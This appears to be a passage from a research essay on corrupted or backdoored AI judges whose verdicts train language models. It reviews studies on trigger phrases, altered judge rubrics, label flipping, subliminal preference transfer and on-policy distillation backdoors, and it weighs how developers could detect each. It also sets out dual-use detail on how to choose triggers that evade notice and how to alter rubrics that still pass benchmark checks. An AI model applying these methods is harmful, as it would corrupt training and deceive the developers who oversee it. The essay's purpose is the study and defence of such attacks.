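The judge's two pairs make up 0.004% of the dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues used 0.5%, which would be 250 pairs here, and they selected their pairs for influence. Sanderson and colleagues got a 92.8% success rate with DPO from a random 1.5% of pairs, which would be 750 here. The judge's total would reach 750 only if the phrase appeared in about three-quarters of the prompts.

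A corrupted judge has more chances to act when the replies in nearly every pair differ in the trait it favours. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, one reply is normally at least slightly more harmful than the other. A judge that favoured the more harmful reply when triggered would have 100 chances rather than two, and a trigger in 1.5% of prompts would match Sanderson and colleagues' poison rate. The same applies to length, because one answer is almost always longer. Experiments with swapped labels are therefore a better guide to judges that favour traits that vary by degree, such as harmfulness or length, than to judges that favour a rare remark.

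The trigger also has to be common enough to learn but rare enough to escape notice. Lai and colleagues faced this trade-off when they planted a trigger through supervised data, because reinforcement learning could strengthen the trigger only if it recurred in the training prompts. They found that standard task instructions meet both requirements. They also found that public datasets can be used to predict well enough which phrases will recur, so keeping the training prompts secret is only a partial defence.

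### Ten triggered prompts and sixteen passes

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used the same triggered judge for both DPO and online training. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which selected 45 studies from 863, has categories for attacks on judges and attacks that use judges, but no separate category for policies trained on a corrupted judge's verdicts. Several studies each cover part of the problem.

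The closest online test with a real trigger uses a teacher instead of a judge. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The students began without the backdoor and trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus a few triggered ones.

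With only ten triggered prompts, the attack success rate for a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size rose from near zero after eight epochs to about 67% after 16. A 7-billion-parameter pair reached 27%, with most of the increase in the last two epochs. When the teacher was larger than the student, ten triggered prompts had no visible effect even after 16 epochs. Without the trigger, students the same size as their teachers gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and were safer than before training.

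Luo and colleagues suggest that the backdoor appears late because the student's likely tokens at first overlap little with the teacher's. In the 3-billion-parameter pair, this overlap grew slowly for eight epochs, then faster as the attack began to work. With a judge, too, the risk depends on the number of passes over the training data as well as the number of triggered prompts.

A teacher can plant a backdoor much more easily than a judge can. In these runs, the teacher's feedback covered the student's 16 most likely next tokens, including ones the student didn't choose, so it could make the first word of a harmful answer more likely before the student had ever written such an answer. A judge that gives one score to a finished answer can't do that, so ten triggered prompts would probably have much less effect through a judge.

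### A judge with altered instructions

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (February 2026) is the closest published test of a corrupted judge whose labels train a policy. The attacker changes only the judge's rubric, the written instructions on what makes one answer better than another. With the altered rubric, the judge must agree with the data's original preference labels about as often as before on a benchmark that the developer checks, but less often on a target set that the developer doesn't check.

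The main judge was Qwen3-14B, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics. The table shows the judge's accuracy with the original rubric and then with the altered one.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Loss on target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback and real-world questions | 72.8% / 73.2% | 61.9% / 52.4% | 9.5 |
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback and creative writing | 72.8% / 72.1% | 59.1% / 54.5% | 4.6 |
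| Harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB | 68.6% / 70.6% | 82.6% / 54.7% | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness: Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% / 69.1% | 69.8% / 62.7% | 7.1 |

The altered rubrics in the first and third rows left the judge little better than chance (about 50%) on the target data. A developer who checked only the benchmark would have seen a slight improvement in both cases.

The researchers then used the rubrics from the first and last rows to label 20,000 existing pairs from each dataset, and trained policies on those labels with DPO for one epoch at a beta of 0.1. They did not train a policy on labels from the judge with the largest loss, 27.9 points. The harmlessness judge they used to label training data had lost 7.1 points.

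To test the policies, they had an outside judge compare answers from a policy trained under the altered rubric with answers from one trained under the original. If the alteration had made no difference, each policy would have won about half the time. These are the altered policy's win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models:

| Labels used in training | Tested on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
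|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

The bias carried over in every case. The outside judge, DeepSeek-V3, had also rewritten the rubrics, but separate reward models gave similar results, with win rates around 40% on the target data.

The win rate is lowest, at 23.9%, on benchmark prompts, where the altered rubric had slightly raised the judge's accuracy. A judge can make as many mistakes as before but on different pairs and in a more consistent direction. One altered rubric, for example, favoured the answer that engaged least with a question, and the resulting policy refused harmless requests.

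This is good evidence that a corrupted judge can pass on a bias through DPO, but it doesn't show that the judge can pass on a backdoor. The rubrics contain no trigger word, and the altered policies did worse on both kinds of prompt. The bias also affected far more labels than a rare trigger could. A 9.5-point loss of accuracy means at least 9.5% of the judge's verdicts changed, or about 1,900 in a set of 20,000. The study didn't test online reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that would have strengthened or weakened the bias.

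### Triggered judges that trained no policy

Tong and colleagues studied judges that do have triggers. When the attacker could choose which training examples to tamper with and set their labels, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data made it give its top score to 81% of answers containing a rare word.

At a 10% poison rate, a rare word in the answer earned the top score 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a rare word in the instruction. By this measure, the instruction trigger, which could give a policy a true backdoor, was less reliable, although Tong and colleagues call instructions just as vulnerable.

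The type of judge also mattered, at least when the attacker was an annotator who could change inputs and labels but couldn't choose which examples the developer used. Under that attack, a judge that scored single answers gave its top score to 25% of answers with the rare word, up from zero. A judge that compared pairs picked the attacker's answer 25% of the time, about the same as before the attack, but 95% of the time when the attacker could also choose the examples. DPO usually relies on pairwise verdicts, so an annotator might have more difficulty attacking through DPO's judge. But each figure comes from only 80 test prompts, and the attack also made the pairwise judge much less accurate on ordinary answers.

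Tong and colleagues didn't train any policy on their judges' verdicts. The model that the judges scored had already learned, from separate training data, to put the trigger in every answer, so they skipped the step where a policy has to produce the trigger by chance and then learn from the reward.

Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges, one trained to score answers and the other to compare them, cut the success rate of the backdoor's rare-word trigger from 94% to zero. A developer could use this defence before the judge labels anything, so it would suit DPO and online training equally well.

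### A platform that flips labels on one topic

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attacker in a position much like a judge's, though no AI judge is involved. A developer uploads preference data to a training platform, and the platform secretly swaps the labels on one topic. The platform sees every pair but writes none of them, so its influence depends on how common the topic is in the data.

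The topic was hate speech, which a classifier found in about a quarter of 6,192 pairs. Entezami and Naseh swapped the labels on 25% to 100% of those pairs (roughly 390 to 1,550). They then trained small reward models and used PPO to train three GPT-2 models, the largest with 762 million parameters.

Swapping every label on the topic lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and the other's from 66.7% to 63.4%. After PPO, a clean reward model generally scored the policies' answers lower, and even the smallest number of swaps noticeably changed the distribution of scores. The largest policy's scores instead moved towards zero under the strongest attack.

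The experiment shows that a common topic can give an attacker hundreds of chances without any added phrase. The topic made up 25% of the dataset, so it was 125 times as common as the phrase in the kettle example. But Entezami and Naseh tested the policies on prompts from a set chosen for its relevance to hate speech, so the results don't show whether the policies behaved normally on other topics. They also didn't train any policies with DPO, so the results can't be compared with it.

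### Preferences with no visible trace

The count of two pairs is based on the assumption that the judge can pass on its preference only through answers that openly praise Larkfield. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a judge can also pass on a preference through other answers. In both, the judge had a preference for a particular animal, but the answers it judged never mentioned animals.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, judged them. For each prompt, the sequences the judge rated highest and lowest out of five formed a preference pair. After DPO on those pairs, the student was more likely than a control model to choose the judge's favourite animal on 96% of test questions for lions, 80% for cats and 44% for pandas.

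In this test, the researchers measured how much the instruction to love an animal changed the probability that the judge assigned to each sequence, and used that in place of an ordinary verdict. When they asked the same model which of two sequences it preferred, the effect disappeared or reversed. A judge with the bias trained into its weights passed on a preference for lions and pandas but not for cats.

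They also ran a second round of DPO on fresh sequences from the trained student, an early step towards online training. The effect shrank by 38% for cats and 28% for lions, but it grew in a second round of supervised training, where the student imitated the judge's favourites. Training on fresh sequences therefore doesn't automatically strengthen a judge's bias.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with GRPO. Their students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers, and a judge built on the same model scored each list by how likely the judge was to write it. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals, and students picked up their judge's preference in 17 of 46 variations of the experiment. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

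The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. The animals that students named in their answers shifted in only two variations. Judges built on a different model family, or on larger models, produced no detectable transfer. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers also influenced one of the two students, but moved its implied choices by at most one percentage point.

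If a judge and a policy share the same base model, all 100 triggered pairs, not just two, might carry a trace of the judge's preference for Larkfield. But neither study used a trigger, and the weak results with ordinary verdicts and unrelated judges suggest that the trace would usually be faint.

### What a developer could inspect afterwards

Fixed pairs and online training leave different evidence behind. The numbers below are for the kettle example.

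| | Fixed pairs | Online training with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stored material | 50,000 labelled pairs | Up to 1.2 million scored answers, if the developer logs them |
| Evidence of the trigger | About 2 corrupted labels | About 24 answers with inflated scores |
| Earliest full inspection | Before the policy trains | After the policy has trained |
| Repair | Relabel the same pairs and retrain | Retrain with another judge, writing new answers |

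The fixed pairs used in direct preference optimization are easier to check and repair. The developer can have a second judge relabel them before the policy learns anything. Even after training, the developer can reuse the same pairs with new labels, because the policy's answers haven't affected the dataset.

Finding two corrupted labels would still be very hard. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Qwen3-14B agreed with the reference labels on only 59% to 83% of the target pairs, even with the original rubric. If two honest judges agreed on 80% of the 50,000 pairs, they would disagree on 10,000. The two corrupted labels would go unnoticed among those disagreements unless someone already suspected Larkfield. The answer trigger would be much easier to find, because "splendid" would appear in the chosen answer in all 990 pairs where only one answer contained it.

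Online logs would show a clearer pattern for the phrase. The judge would rank praise for Larkfield first in all 23 groups where the prompt contained "by next Tuesday", and usually near the bottom elsewhere. The logs would also show whether praise became more common on triggered prompts as training went on. But the policy would have been learning from the same rankings, so they would have shaped its later answers. Rescoring those answers with an uncorrupted judge could reveal the problem, but wouldn't recreate the answers an uncorrupted policy would have written.

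To be useful, the logs must record which answers the judge scored together. Kim and Choi found that replacing the scores in each group with simple ranks did not detectably change how much of the judge's preference the student learned. The part of the score that all judges shared was 10 to 100 times larger than the part that carried the preference, so a check of average scores would miss the preference. They propose testing a judge before training by having it score the policy's own answers, then checking whether the scores show a suspected preference and would push the policy towards it. This could catch a bias that the developer thinks to test for, but it could catch a hidden trigger only if the test prompts contained it.

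PPO with a separate reward model leaves the developer with the labelled pairs, the logs and the reward model. The developer can test the reward model on chosen prompts without training a policy.

On either route, the developer can also inspect the judge's rubric, but this may not reveal that it was altered. In blind comparisons, human and AI reviewers generally rated the altered rubrics above the originals. Taking a majority vote of three judges with the same altered rubric recovered at most 3.7 points of lost accuracy. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark cut the loss on real-world questions from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged.

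The stored prompts may be more useful, because a phrase that never appears in them can't have influenced the judge's verdicts. A developer who still has the judge can remove a recurring phrase from the prompts, have the judge compare the same answers again, and look for phrases whose removal often reverses the verdict. This works with both stored pairs and online logs, but it requires many extra calls to the judge and would miss a trigger that depends on style or topic.
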